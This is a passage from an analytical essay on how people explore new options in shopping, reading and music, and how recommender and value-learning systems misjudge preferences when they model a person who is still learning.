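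Comparing two models tests more directly for an uncertainty bonus. The first model predicted choices from the reader's ratings of similar books, with softmax noise. The second added a bonus for books unlike those the reader had already read. On Amazon, the bonus raised the pseudo-R² from 0.015 to 0.107. Since each choice was between two options, this means that the typical probability the model assigned to the chosen book rose from 50.5 to 54 per cent.

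Much of this improvement could come from the artificial option, which is the average of all the books and so lies in the middle of the space. Two random books were 1.30 units apart on average. A typical book is closer to the middle than to another random book by a factor of about √2, so it is only about 0.92 units from the artificial one. Even books that the same reader chose consecutively were 1.17 units apart. The artificial book is therefore probably closer to a reader's past books than most real books are, so the model assigns it less uncertainty. Almost any book the reader picks will then look like the more uncertain option, and a model with an uncertainty bonus will fit better even if the reader has no interest in uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial option biases the comparison in ways they can't determine. The food-order models may have the same problem.

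The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know every book that a participant could have picked. The bonus still raised the pseudo-R² from 0.116 to 0.165, which is much better evidence. Amazon's recommendations can't explain this result either, though they may explain some of the similarity between books that its customers bought in a row.

However, an "uncertain" book in this model is one unlike the books a person has already picked. Someone who wants a change after two crime novels will also pick such a book, even if she knows exactly what to expect from it. People who said they enjoyed learning new things had larger bonuses (p = 0.005), but they also got more enjoyment than others from books that differed from the last one (p = 0.047). They may have picked unfamiliar books because they expected to like them, rather than to make better choices later.

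A customer's circumstances can also change what she orders. *Recommender for Its Purpose* (2024) found that food delivery data from three cities contained many repeat orders, and that the customer's situation affected these differently from orders that were new to her. For example, a first order from a sandwich shop may only mean that she is at work that day.

### Supermarket shoppers who stay with a product

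The longer supermarket shoppers have been buying the same product, the less likely they are to switch, which is hard to reconcile with how people explore in laboratory studies. Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues found this pattern in several years of purchases by more than 280,000 shoppers in six categories: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt. According to *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), earlier studies with monetary rewards had found that people become more likely to try an uncertain option the longer they stay with one of known value. Trying the uncertain option makes sense if the alternatives may have changed in the meantime.

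In *When people are willing to try new products*, Love told Bainbridge that the researchers selected people with at least 50 purchases in a category and predicted each purchase only from the number of times in a row the shopper had bought the same product. About 10 per cent of shoppers showed the opposite pattern and became more likely to switch as time went on. People who showed the main pattern strongly in one category tended to show it in others. Overall, shoppers tried other products as often in the last two and a half years of the data as in the first two and a half, so switching did not fade as they gained experience.

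The researchers also tested their model with coupons. In existing data, shoppers who had bought the same product many times in a row were quicker to redeem coupons for that product and slower to redeem coupons for a new one. These data covered only the coupons that people had used, so the researchers sent coupons to thousands of shoppers. Those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely as others to use a coupon for a new product.

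Riefer and colleagues explain these results by proposing that preferences follow choices. A shopper may pick a coffee more or less by accident, come to think of it as her coffee and like it more because she keeps buying it. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, turned this idea into a model. Each product has a set of attributes, and the shopper has an ideal value for each attribute. The appeal of product i is

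aᵢ = −γ √( Σⱼ wⱼ (oᵢⱼ − pⱼ)² )

where oᵢⱼ is the product's value on attribute j, pⱼ is her ideal value, wⱼ is how much attention she pays to that attribute and γ sets how strongly the match affects her choice. A softmax rule turns appeal into probabilities. After each choice, her ideal moves towards the product she chose, and she pays more attention to whatever distinguishes it from the one she rejected.

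Suppose two beers differ only in the colour of their labels, with values of 0.8 and 0.2. A shopper whose ideal is 0.5 is equally likely to choose either. If she happens to choose the first and her ideal moves to 0.6, then with γ = 5 and w = 1 she will choose it 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent if her ideal reaches 0.7, even though she has learned nothing about how either beer tastes. In a simulation of 10,000 choices, a few random picks at the start gave the simulated shopper a strong preference in the same way.

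Hornsby and Love also found signs of this process in people. Participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were then more likely to agree with a political view their chosen candidate revealed, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. This is good evidence that a choice can change what people say they believe, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens when people buy household products such as toilet paper.

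The supermarket pattern could also arise because people's needs change, even if their preferences don't. A shopper might make half her purchases in settled periods, when she switches product 5 per cent of the time, and half in unsettled periods, perhaps when she has guests or is on a diet, when she switches 50 per cent of the time. If the periods are long, she will switch again on 46 per cent of the purchases that directly follow a switch. After five repeat purchases this falls to 18 per cent, and after ten to 6 per cent. The rate falls because a longer run makes it more likely that she is in a settled period, even though she likes the product no more than before.

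Fitting the model to each shopper separately removes permanent differences between people, but not these changes within one person's life. The coupon campaign doesn't remove them either, because a shopper who has just switched is more likely to be in an unsettled period and therefore open to another product.

Shared loyalty cards could have a similar effect. If two people with different favourites use the same card, their purchases look like those of one person who keeps switching. When one of them goes away, the card shows a long run of the other's favourite. Promotions may matter too, since the model left out prices, and a shopper who buys whatever is cheapest may switch several times during a price war. Love told Bainbridge he doesn't really know why people eventually switch, and suggested their usual product may not be on the shelf.

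If people come to like what they choose, readers' ratings could rise over time even if they never learned to choose better books. Gong and colleagues therefore checked other people's ratings of the same books. As readers read more, they also chose books with higher average Goodreads ratings, so a growing fondness for their own choices can't be the whole explanation. But the correlation was only 0.034, and Amazon's recommendations could have produced it.

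### Choosing music and getting tired of it

Purchase records rarely show how much people enjoyed what they bought. In a music experiment that did measure enjoyment, 140 people, most of them students, chose a style of music 50 times. After each choice they listened to a one-minute sample and rated it out of 10. Of these participants, 68 chose among four familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. At the end, participants received a recording of ten tracks based on their ratings, so they had a reason to rate honestly.

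The researchers modelled a participant's enjoyment as her taste for the sample plus a term for satiation, α / (1 + n), where n is the number of times she has heard that style, including this one. They estimated α at 1.84 for familiar music, so the term adds 0.92 points to the first sample of a style but only 0.17 to the tenth.

Participants often chose a style other than the one they were predicted to enjoy most. A model that included random exploration fit much better than one without it, and in the best model the randomness decreased over the 50 rounds and depended on how open to experience a person was. The randomness started higher for unfamiliar music and halved in about 13 rounds, compared with about 19 for familiar music. After the early rounds, people did not choose the style with the highest predicted enjoyment 61.5 per cent of the time when the music was unfamiliar and 44.7 per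 cent when it was familiar. Choosing at random among the four styles would give 75 per cent.

These results fit the idea that choices are more variable when people have more to learn. They don't show that the exploration was random rather than directed, because none of the models included a bonus for uncertain styles. As in any single bandit game, randomness could have fallen either because people knew more or because they had fewer choices left to make.

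The model's treatment of satiation is also a problem, because the count n only goes up, so a listener who is tired of rap stays tired of it. Real listeners may want to hear it again after a few minutes of jazz. Someone who rotates among styles for this reason will often seem to pass over her favourite, and the model will classify this as random exploration.

The benefits of early exploration suggest that satiation does matter. If people were exploring to discover their tastes, exploring early should have helped most with unfamiliar music. But among people who heard unfamiliar styles, those who spread their choices widely over the first 12 rounds gave the same average rating over the whole session as those who did not (4.87). Among people who heard familiar styles, those who explored widely early on gave higher ratings (5.68 against 5.43, p = 0.004), and their enjoyment held up better in the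 second half. Listeners who knew the styles had less to learn, so the advantage probably came more from variety than from information. However, people were not randomly assigned to explore early, so those who did may have had broader tastes and enjoyed the session more for that reason.

### Discovery on streaming services

Streaming services record when a person first plays a song, but the listener may not have chosen it. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) distinguished songs that listeners to the French service Deezer found themselves from those suggested by an algorithm and those on lists compiled by Deezer's staff. The data covered about 51 million plays by 8,639 subscribers in 2019. In the largest group, which made up 62 per cent of subscribers, a typical listener chose 94 per cent of plays herself. But in another group, which made up 11 per cent, the algorithm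 typically supplied 58 per cent of plays. When a listener in that group plays a new song, she has often accepted a suggestion and may not have been looking for anything new.

Villermet and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different songs a person played by her total number of plays. The ratio was lower for people who listened more, but it falls as plays accumulate even if a person's behaviour never changes, so this result doesn't by itself show that exploration falls with experience. Someone who picks at random from the same 1,000 songs will have a ratio of about 0.79 after 500 plays and 0.20 after 5,000, because she runs out of songs she hasn't played.

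A better measure is how much music a person discovers in a fixed period. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) grouped songs into 128 clusters that roughly correspond to genres. They then counted how many clusters each of 4,070 Deezer users played for the first time in one week, after six months of listening. They also asked users whether they agreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them. Users who strongly disagreed discovered about 7 new clusters and those who agreed discovered about 8.5, but the correlation across all users was only 0.06. A person's stated interest in unfamiliar styles therefore predicts very little about how much new music they will play.

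Moscati and colleagues also found that the first song people listened to in a new cluster tended to be more popular than the cluster's average song and less typical of its genre. Later songs were less popular and more typical. We would expect the reverse from someone who wants to learn about a genre as quickly as possible, since she would learn more from a typical song. People may start with hits because they expect to like them, or because those are the songs they come across.

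The researchers left out any song that a user played only once during the year, to make sure that users had become familiar with the songs in the data. But a listener who tries a song, dislikes it and never plays it again has still explored. Removing these plays makes discovery look more successful than it was and hides how people respond to bad outcomes.

People also listen to different music when their daily lives change. Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, studied 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. For each month, they measured how much a person's music differed from what that person had played in the previous six months. The difference was larger when people travelled further from home, during the first Covid-19 lockdowns, and again when countries reopened. Listening changed more in South Africa, which had a strict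 national lockdown, than in Australia, which did not (by 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no change in taste, p < 0.001).

The comparison between the two countries is good evidence that disruption changes what people play, but weaker evidence that the change is exploration. The same measure rises around the winter holidays, when people play Christmas songs they have known all their lives. It may also rise when people are stuck at home because they want calmer music or because their children are using their accounts.

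Recommendations can change how willing people are to explore, as well as what they see. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), people unfamiliar with electronic music listened to recommended tracks over a series of sessions. Those who heard a more diverse selection became more willing to explore playlists of that music. Earlier recommendations may therefore influence even the songs that listeners search for themselves.

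### Telling an explorer from someone who wants a change

We can learn little about why a customer chose a new restaurant from her first order there. We can learn more from what she does next, and from what she does when trying something new can't improve any later choice. The table shows what we would expect under each of four motives or causes.

| Why she tries something new | After a long run with one option | If the new option is better | When only one choice is left |
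| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To choose better later | Tries others more if they may have changed | Stays with it | Stops trying new options |
| She is tired of the old option | Becomes more likely to switch | Often returns to the old one after a break | Still switches |
| By accident, and her preferences then follow her choices | Becomes less likely to switch | Stays, but would also stay with a slightly worse one | No particular change |
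| Her needs have changed | Seems less likely to switch | Returns when the old need does | No particular change |

No single column identifies exploration. The last is the most useful, but none of these field studies could examine it because the researchers didn't know how many more times a customer expected to order dinner or buy coffee. Laboratory experiments can set this number. In a version of the restaurant problem with 2,520 participants, Christian et al. (2026) found in *Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem* that people steadily lowered their standards as the remaining trials ran out, and late in the task were willing to settle for a known option they would have passed over earlier.

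Some customers outside the laboratory also know when their last choice will come. A food delivery service could compare exchange students in their final month with students who are staying another year. The departing students should order from new restaurants less often if students do so mainly to find places they can return to, but about as often if they do so because they are tired of the old ones. However, departing students might also be curious about places they would otherwise miss, which could hide a drop in orders meant to find places to return to.

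A service could test for directed exploration by changing how much customers know. For restaurants with the same average rating, it could show a random group of customers that the rating came from thousands of reviews and hide the number of reviews from the others. Comparing how often the two groups try the same restaurant would show whether uncertainty attracts customers or puts them off. The service would also need to record every restaurant that appeared on the screen, so that researchers would know which options each customer turned down. To find out whether customers who are attracted to uncertainty want to use what they learn, it would have to repeat the comparison among people who are about to leave and would have little chance to use it.

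## What does a value learner get wrong when it watches someone explore?

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what she chooses. A simple example is a delivery app that ranks restaurants by a customer's past orders. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) describes recommender systems in general as working from people's behaviour and their ratings of things they have already tried. Inverse reinforcement learning, the more formal version, searches for the rewards that would make a person's observed actions sensible.

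Value learners have to allow for human mistakes, and many do so with the softmax rule. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually set the noise parameter to a constant or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Such a system assumes that the person already knows how much she likes each option and makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but neither is true of someone who is exploring.

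### How the system misjudges a preference

Suppose the woman in the new city is choosing between two restaurants, and her choices follow the Horizon Task model with no side preference. ΔR is again the first restaurant's lead in her own estimates, AΔI is the effect of her information bonus, and sH is her noise. She chooses the first restaurant with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + AΔI) / sH))

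The system assumes a simpler rule, in which D is the difference in value it is trying to find and s0 is the noise it takes for granted:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D / s0))

If it sees many choices that she made with the same beliefs, its best estimate of D is the one that reproduces how often she chose the first restaurant. The two formulas give the same probability when D / s0 equals (ΔR + AΔI) / sH, so the system infers

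D = (s0 / sH)(ΔR + AΔI)

Suppose the system assumes a noise of 6 points, but she has months of dinners ahead and her noise is 12. (People's noise roughly doubled from short to long games of the Horizon Task.) When she knows both restaurants equally well and prefers the first by 8 points, she chooses it 66 per cent of the time. Someone with a noise of 6 would choose it that often if they preferred it by only 4 points, so the system infers that she prefers it by 4 points, half the true amount.

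Halving every difference leaves the order of the restaurants unchanged, and some systems need only the order. The error matters when a system weighs a preference against something else. If delivery from the better restaurant costs an extra amount that is worth 5 points to her, she should pay it for a lead of 8, but the system will advise against it because it estimates the lead at 4. The error also distorts comparisons between people. A student who is about to leave the city, with a noise of 6, will seem to care twice as much about food as a new arrival with the same tastes.

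The bonus can reverse the order. Suppose she expects a restaurant she has never tried to be 4 points worse than her usual one, and her bonus for trying it is 8. She chooses it 58 per cent of the time, and the system concludes that she likes it better by 2 points. If the app then recommends it on her last night in town, when she can no longer use what she would learn, it sends her to the dinner she expected to enjoy less. (If part of her bonus is curiosity, that part is a real preference, but it may disappear once she has tried the place.)

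This can happen even when the system's predictions don't look bad. In the first example, it predicted that she would choose the better restaurant 79 per cent of the time, and she chose it 66 per cent of the time, yet its estimate of the size of her preference was off by half. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to values, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the mismatch between the real and assumed choice probabilities. A better model of the person therefore lowers this limit on the error, but the constant can be large. Without the smoothness condition, they constructed behaviour that differed only slightly from the assumed model but produced a very large error. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly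 the actions the system observes, and they think this is unlikely in practice.

### Fitting the noise

The learner could estimate the person's decision noise instead of assuming it, but it would need some choices where the difference in value between the options is already known. Without them, it can't distinguish a weak preference with little noise from a strong preference with more noise, because both produce the same choices.

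Ghosal and colleagues calibrated the noise level by giving simulated people a known goal and finding the level that best explained how they pursued it. They then used that level to infer an unknown goal. When the simulated people followed a softmax rule, this method worked about as well as knowing their true noise level. It also beat the default setting in a test with seven real users, who steered through a grid with slippery controls.

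Suppose calibration with restaurants she knows well gives the correct noise of 12. Then s0 / sH is 1, and the system infers ΔR + AΔI. The table compares this with the result for the fixed noise of 6, again with a bonus of 8.

| What she believes about the option | How often she chooses it | Inferred lead, noise fixed at 6 | Inferred lead, noise fitted at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally familiar, 8 points better | 66% | +4 | +8 |
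| Less familiar, 8 points worse | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Less familiar, 4 points worse | 58% | +2 | +4 |
| Less familiar, 8 points better | 79% | +8 | +16 |

Fitting the noise corrects the first row but makes the last two worse. When the noise was fixed too low, the system halved everything, including her information bonus, whereas now it counts the whole bonus as liking. In the last row, the fixed-noise system was right by accident, because the bonus doubled the apparent lead and the low noise setting halved it again. Testing that system only on cases like this would reveal neither error.

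Calibrating with unfamiliar options causes a different problem. Suppose she expects a new restaurant to be 12 points worse than her usual one, and the system is given that figure. Because of her information bonus for the new restaurant, she chooses the usual one only 58 per cent of the time, so a system that ignores the bonus estimates her noise at 36 instead of 12. It then estimates an 8-point preference between two familiar restaurants at 24 points. Pooling choices from different horizons also distorts the estimates. Suppose every calibration choice has an 8-point gap, but half are last choices with a noise of 6 and half are early choices with a noise of 12. The fitted noise is about 8.2, so the system estimates an 8-point preference at 10.9 points when she has one choice left and 5.5 when she has many.

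Ghosal and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting the noise helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimists, who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. I expect an information bonus to behave more like optimism than short-sightedness.

 Both push choices in a particular direction, and changing the assumed spread of choices can't undo a shift.

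When the system has seen only a few choices, assuming too little noise also makes it overconfident. Suppose it starts with two equally likely possibilities, that the usual restaurant is 8 points better or that the new one is. After she orders from the new one once, a system that assumes a noise of 6 is 79 per cent sure that she prefers it, while a system that assumes the correct noise of 12 is 66 per cent sure. After three such orders, they are 98 and 88 per cent sure. If she spent those three evenings finding out whether she liked the place, the first system is almost certain about something she hasn't decided yet. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little when a good estimate isn't available.

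### The restaurant she never went back to

Even a system that recovered ΔR exactly would recover only her beliefs about the restaurants, which come from the meals she has chosen to eat.

Suppose a diner knows from long experience that her usual restaurant is worth 55 points to her. A new one would be worth 60 on average, but single meals vary with a standard deviation of 8, so her first meal there has a 27 per cent chance of falling below 55. If she judges the place by that meal, she stops going and never finds out that she was unlucky. Now suppose the new restaurant is worth only 50 on average. There is again a 27 per cent chance that the first meal misleads her, this time by being better than 55, but she then goes back and learns from later meals that the restaurant is worse than her usual one.

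*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that has jumped on a hot stove. Fujikawa writes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that the cat would never jump even on a cold one. Denrell and March showed that people who repeat whatever has worked will be biased against risky and novel options, even if they don't dislike risk or novelty.

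A value learner makes this worse by treating her absence from the new restaurant as evidence that she prefers the usual one. If she has ordered once from the new restaurant and 40 times from the usual one, a softmax system with a noise of 6 infers that she prefers the usual one by 6 × ln(40), or 22 points. She would actually like the new one better by 5 points. After 400 orders from the usual one, the inferred lead grows to 36 points. The longer record increases the error because neither she nor the system learns anything about the new restaurant from the later orders.

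The bias can appear even when a person doesn't avoid a place completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example with payoffs that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A person sees two payoffs, then ten more if their average was positive but only one more if it was not. The expected average of all her payoffs is −0.141, and the average is negative for 58.7 per cent of people. With a standard deviation of 8, the bias would be about 1.1 points. The bias arises because ten more payoffs dilute a high first average much more than one more payoff dilutes a low one. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, but one of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67.

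Better reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that people who update their beliefs perfectly are right on average, but if they sample an option more after a good start, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the average value of such options. A minority with high estimates offsets them in the average. Combining many customers' ratings doesn't necessarily help either, because a product with poor reviews attracts few new buyers who could correct its rating.

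Experiments with people give a more mixed picture. In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, participants who had an unlucky start in a balloon-pumping game kept pumping less after the experimenters stopped manipulating their luck. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, showed people 12 draws from one bag of balls and 4 from another to suggest that one was better, then let them draw from either bag. The bags had identical contents. The false impression lasted when participants could lose something on a draw, but not when they could only win or get nothing. The impression came from unequal numbers of draws rather than an unlucky payoff, so this isn't a direct test of the hot stove effect. Still, it suggests that a value learner should be more careful about inferring dislike when the person was trying to avoid something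 bad.

The noise that makes her choices hard to interpret also protects her against this trap. The noisier her choices are, the more often she goes back to a restaurant that looks worse to her, so she is more likely to discover that a bad first meal there was just unlucky. Denrell and March make the same point about slow or imprecise learning, but add that it also keeps people going back to options that really are bad.

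### When the system chooses for her

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a system that acts on its guesses while the person is still learning what she likes. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan gives the example of divisive foods such as durian, which are hard to judge without tasting.

In each round of the task, a person asks for one of several arms. A robot sees her request and pulls an arm, which may not be the one she asked for. She sees the payoff but the robot doesn't, so it has to work out from her requests alone which arm is best for her.

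This is easy if she already knows what she likes and asks for the best arm more often than any other. The robot can count her requests and always pull the arm she has asked for most. Her mistakes then matter less and less, and Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. With two arms, the limit is

(difference in value) / (√f₁ − √f₂)²

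where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of her requests that go to the better and the worse arm. If the arms differ by 8 points and she asks for the better one 66 per cent of the time, the limit is about 150 points. On her own she would lose 2.7 points per choice on average, and pass that total after 56 choices. The robot needs to know neither her noise nor the size of her preference.

The same rule can fail with a greedy learner, who always asks for the arm with the best average so far. Suppose she knows that one arm pays 55, and the other, which averages 60, pays 48 on her first try. She starts asking for the 55-point arm. Once that arm leads the count, the robot pulls it too, so she sees no further payoffs from the other arm. Her estimate of that arm stays at 48, so she keeps asking for the 55-point arm and its lead grows. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with a probability above zero,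 so the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero.

By itself, the proof shows that the robot misses a chance to help her, not that it harms her, because a greedy learner could get stuck in this way without a robot. Chan and colleagues also describe a robot that mostly follows her most frequent request but occasionally pulls each of the other arms, less often as time goes on. She sees more results from the arm she dropped, so her estimate of it improves and her requests change. With this robot, the average loss does shrink to zero.

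The robot that counts requests can harm someone who sometimes explores. If she asks for a random arm in one round out of ten, she would eventually return to the dropped arm on her own. But the robot treats that request as a slip and pulls her usual arm instead, so she doesn't get to try the dropped arm again. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls the failure with a greedy learner the paper's main result, because a robot that ignores a person's learning may prevent her from finding out what she prefers.

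To measure the loss, Chan and colleagues simulated people playing 50 rounds with four arms that each paid 1 or 0. They trained one robot for each way the simulated people learned, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best arm and only made random slips. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total payoff compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained on her way of learning | Robot that assumes she knows the best arm |
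| --- | --- | --- |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that paid, leaves one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Uncertainty bonus with softmax noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong assumption left four of the five simulated players worse off than they would have been alone. Even the robot with the right assumption slightly hurt the Gittins player, who already chose almost perfectly, because the training method was approximate. The exception was the player who used an uncertainty bonus with softmax noise, the rule in the table that most resembles people in the Horizon Task. The robot with the wrong assumption still helped this player, though it provided only about half the possible benefit. Perhaps the player's noise hurt her more than the loss of exploration did. The simulations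 therefore show that ignoring someone's learning can do harm, but they are weak evidence that it usually would with real people. According to Chan's review, the setting may also be too simple, and the paper would have been stronger with human data.

### Why a poor chooser can be easier to help

The person who gained most in the simulations follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. After a payoff of 1 she asks for the same arm again, and after a 0 she asks for a different one at random. This is a poor strategy for someone on her own because she never settles on the better arm. If there are two arms, and one pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, she keeps choosing the worse one about a quarter of the time.

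But the robot can infer exactly what she received from each pull, because she asks for the same arm again if it paid and for a different one if it didn't. It can therefore record the payoffs as if it had seen them itself, and use the best available strategy. Over the 50 rounds, she received 3.5 fewer payoffs with the robot's help than she would have by always having the best arm, while the best unassisted player received 3.2 fewer.

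Across 12 versions of these strategies, people lost less with help when their first five requests revealed more about which arm was best (r = −0.82). More consistent choosers tended to be easier to help, since random choices make it harder to tell what someone has learned. But a robot that ignores learning can't use even clear evidence of it. When the win-stay-lose-shift player switches arms, the robot infers that she prefers the new arm, when in fact she switched because the old one had just given no reward.

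### New customers and long records

The errors are largest when the system has seen only a few choices, which is also when people tend to explore most. Chan and colleagues tested how well a system could infer the arms' payoff rates from five choices if it assumed that the person already knew them. For three of the five kinds of learner, the system gave the true rates a lower probability density after seeing the choices than before, so it would have done better to ignore the choices. An app that draws conclusions from a new customer's first week has much the same problem.

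Later choices are safer evidence of what a person prefers, because by then she has learned more and behaves more like the chooser the system assumes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated someone learning to move around a small grid, with 25 possible sets of preferences. A system that treated her behaviour as fixed did worst with her earliest attempts and better with later ones. But its combined estimate from all 181 attempts gave her true preferences a probability barely above the initial 4 per cent. A long record doesn't help much if the system keeps counting the early choices as evidence of what she likes. Leaving them out would be a simple improvement, similar to letting people practise before collecting data in an experiment.

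If a system only needs to find the best option, it may not matter how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that a system can do almost as well as a no-regret learner by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who has stopped going to a good restaurant for the wrong reason, because she isn't a no-regret learner. It also applies to a system that only watches.

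Once a system gives advice, it can discover some mistakes more easily than others. If an app mistakes a diner's curiosity about a Thai restaurant for liking, it will recommend the place, and she will soon learn whether the food is good. Her later orders can then correct the app. If the app mistakes one unlucky meal for dislike, it will move the restaurant down the list, where she is less likely to see it and try it again. When she doesn't return, that will look like further evidence that she dislikes it.

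## Can preferences be recovered from someone who is still learning?

Suppose an app records which restaurant the woman in the new city chooses each evening, but not how much she enjoys the meal. Working out from this record how good each restaurant is for her is an inverse bandit problem. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that researchers have given much more attention to the ordinary bandit problem of how to choose well.

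Someone who already knows what she likes goes to her favourite restaurant every night, so her choices show which one is best but not how much worse the others are. Someone who is still learning also tries the others, and how long she keeps trying them may depend on how much worse they are. In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could work out what an agent wants by watching it while it learns rather than afterwards.

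### What giving up on an option reveals

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) showed how preferences can be recovered from learners who follow certain rules. The simplest rule is successive elimination. The chooser tries two options equally often, averages the payoffs from each, and puts a margin of error around each average. The margins shrink as she sees more payoffs, and she drops the option with the lower average as soon as the two ranges no longer overlap.

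Just before she dropped it, the ranges still overlapped. The difference between the two averages must therefore be almost exactly the sum of the two margins. An observer who knows how she sets her margins can calculate them from the number of times she has tried each option, without seeing a single payoff. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard version of the rule gives

gap ≈ 2 √(2 ln T / n)

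where T is the total number of choices and n is the number of times she tried each option before dropping one. If T is 1,000 and she drops an option after 100 tries of each, it is about 0.74 worse. If she takes 400 tries of each, it is about 0.37 worse.

A UCB chooser never permanently drops an option, so Guo and colleagues use the last time she tried the worse option before returning to her favourite. At that point, average payoff plus uncertainty bonus was nearly equal for the two options, so the difference in average payoff is about the same as the difference in bonus. If she had tried the worse option 50 times and the favourite 400 times, the bonuses would be 0.53 and 0.19, and the difference in average payoff would be about 0.34.

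An observer who knows the form of the margins but not their overall size can still compare the gaps between options. For example, the record might show that one restaurant falls short of her favourite by twice as much as another does.

These margins are far too wide to describe a real diner. With a year of dinners ahead, someone following the elimination rule would eat at least 48 times at each of two restaurants before dropping one, even if every meal was perfect at one and worthless at the other. If a diner dropped one after a single meal at each, the formula would put the gap in quality between them at 6.9, when the largest possible gap is 1. An observer would have to learn from people's behaviour how much evidence they want before giving up on an option.

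### Why a chooser who explores little reveals little

Guo and colleagues also proved a limit for every kind of chooser and every method of estimation. If someone tries an option n times on average, there are always possible payoffs for which the observer's expected error about that option is at least

1 / (16 √n)

The result assumes payoffs of 0 or 1, averages between 0.25 and 0.75, and at least one try on average. The limit is about 0.06 for one try and 0.006 for 100. These figures are optimistic, because even someone who saw the payoffs could have a standard error of about 0.5 after one try and 0.05 after 100. The useful part of the result is that the limit falls with the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as many. The observer can't get around this by analysing the choices better, because the chooser herself has seen only n payoffs from the option.

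For the elimination and UCB rules, the estimates come close to this limit. Apart from a factor that grows slowly with n, their error shrinks as fast as it would if the observer had seen the payoffs.

Someone who chooses well soon tries bad options only rarely. Under the most efficient rules, the number of times she tries a bad option grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices. Getting four times as many tries as she makes in 1,000 choices would take a trillion choices. The worst options are the hardest to measure because she tries them least. In simulations, Guo and colleagues got more accurate estimates from choosers who explored more and so gave up more reward.

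The diner who never went back to a good restaurant after one unlucky meal is an extreme case, because her n stays at 1.

### When the record shows only the favourite

The switching method also requires a chooser whose amount of exploration depends on what she finds. Suppose a diner with 1,000 dinners ahead chooses at random for the first 100 and then always goes to the restaurant with the best average. If she lengthens the random period suitably as the number of dinners grows, her average loss shrinks to zero, which makes her a no-regret learner. But she stops exploring after dinner 100 whether the restaurants differ a little or a lot, so we can infer from her choices which one looked best to her, but not by how much.

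Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a more general result. An observer who knows only that someone is a no-regret learner can identify her best option but can't, in general, recover how much she prefers it. Their proof uses a learner who chooses the same option every time. She loses nothing by this whether all the options are equally good or only that one is worth having. Her choices are the same in both cases, so any estimate of how much she prefers that option must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

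This doesn't contradict the results for elimination and UCB choosers, because they would have tried the other options. The term "no-regret learner" describes how well someone does in the long run but doesn't specify how she explores.

More is possible if her choices follow a softmax rule and her estimates settle on the true values. She then keeps choosing every option some of the time, and the shares reveal the sizes of her preferences:

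Q(A) − Q(B) = σ ln(share of A / share of B)

The value learner used this same calculation when it was wrong about the restaurant the diner never went back to. The calculation works here because the diner's estimates are assumed to become correct, which rules out that kind of lasting mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results still hold when payoffs vary from one try to the next, which makes an unlucky first meal possible.

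The estimate is also imprecise for options she rarely chooses. With a known noise of 6 points and 100 independent choices, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points if she chooses both options equally often, and 4.3 points if she chooses one of them only 2 per cent of the time. If the noise σ is unknown or changes with the horizon, her choice shares don't give the correct size of the gap even with unlimited data.

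### Recovering what she currently believes

An observer might instead try to recover what a person believes at the moment. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, did this for choosers who use Thompson sampling or something close to it. With two options, the idea follows from the earlier formula P(A) = Φ(V / TU), which can be solved for the difference in estimated value:

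V = TU × Φ⁻¹(P(A))

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a probability back into a distance along the bell curve. If total uncertainty (TU) is 6 points and she chooses A 70 per cent of the time, she currently thinks A is 3.1 points better. The observer can work out TU without seeing the payoffs, because in this model it depends only on how often she has tried each option, how uncertain she was at the start and how much payoffs vary.

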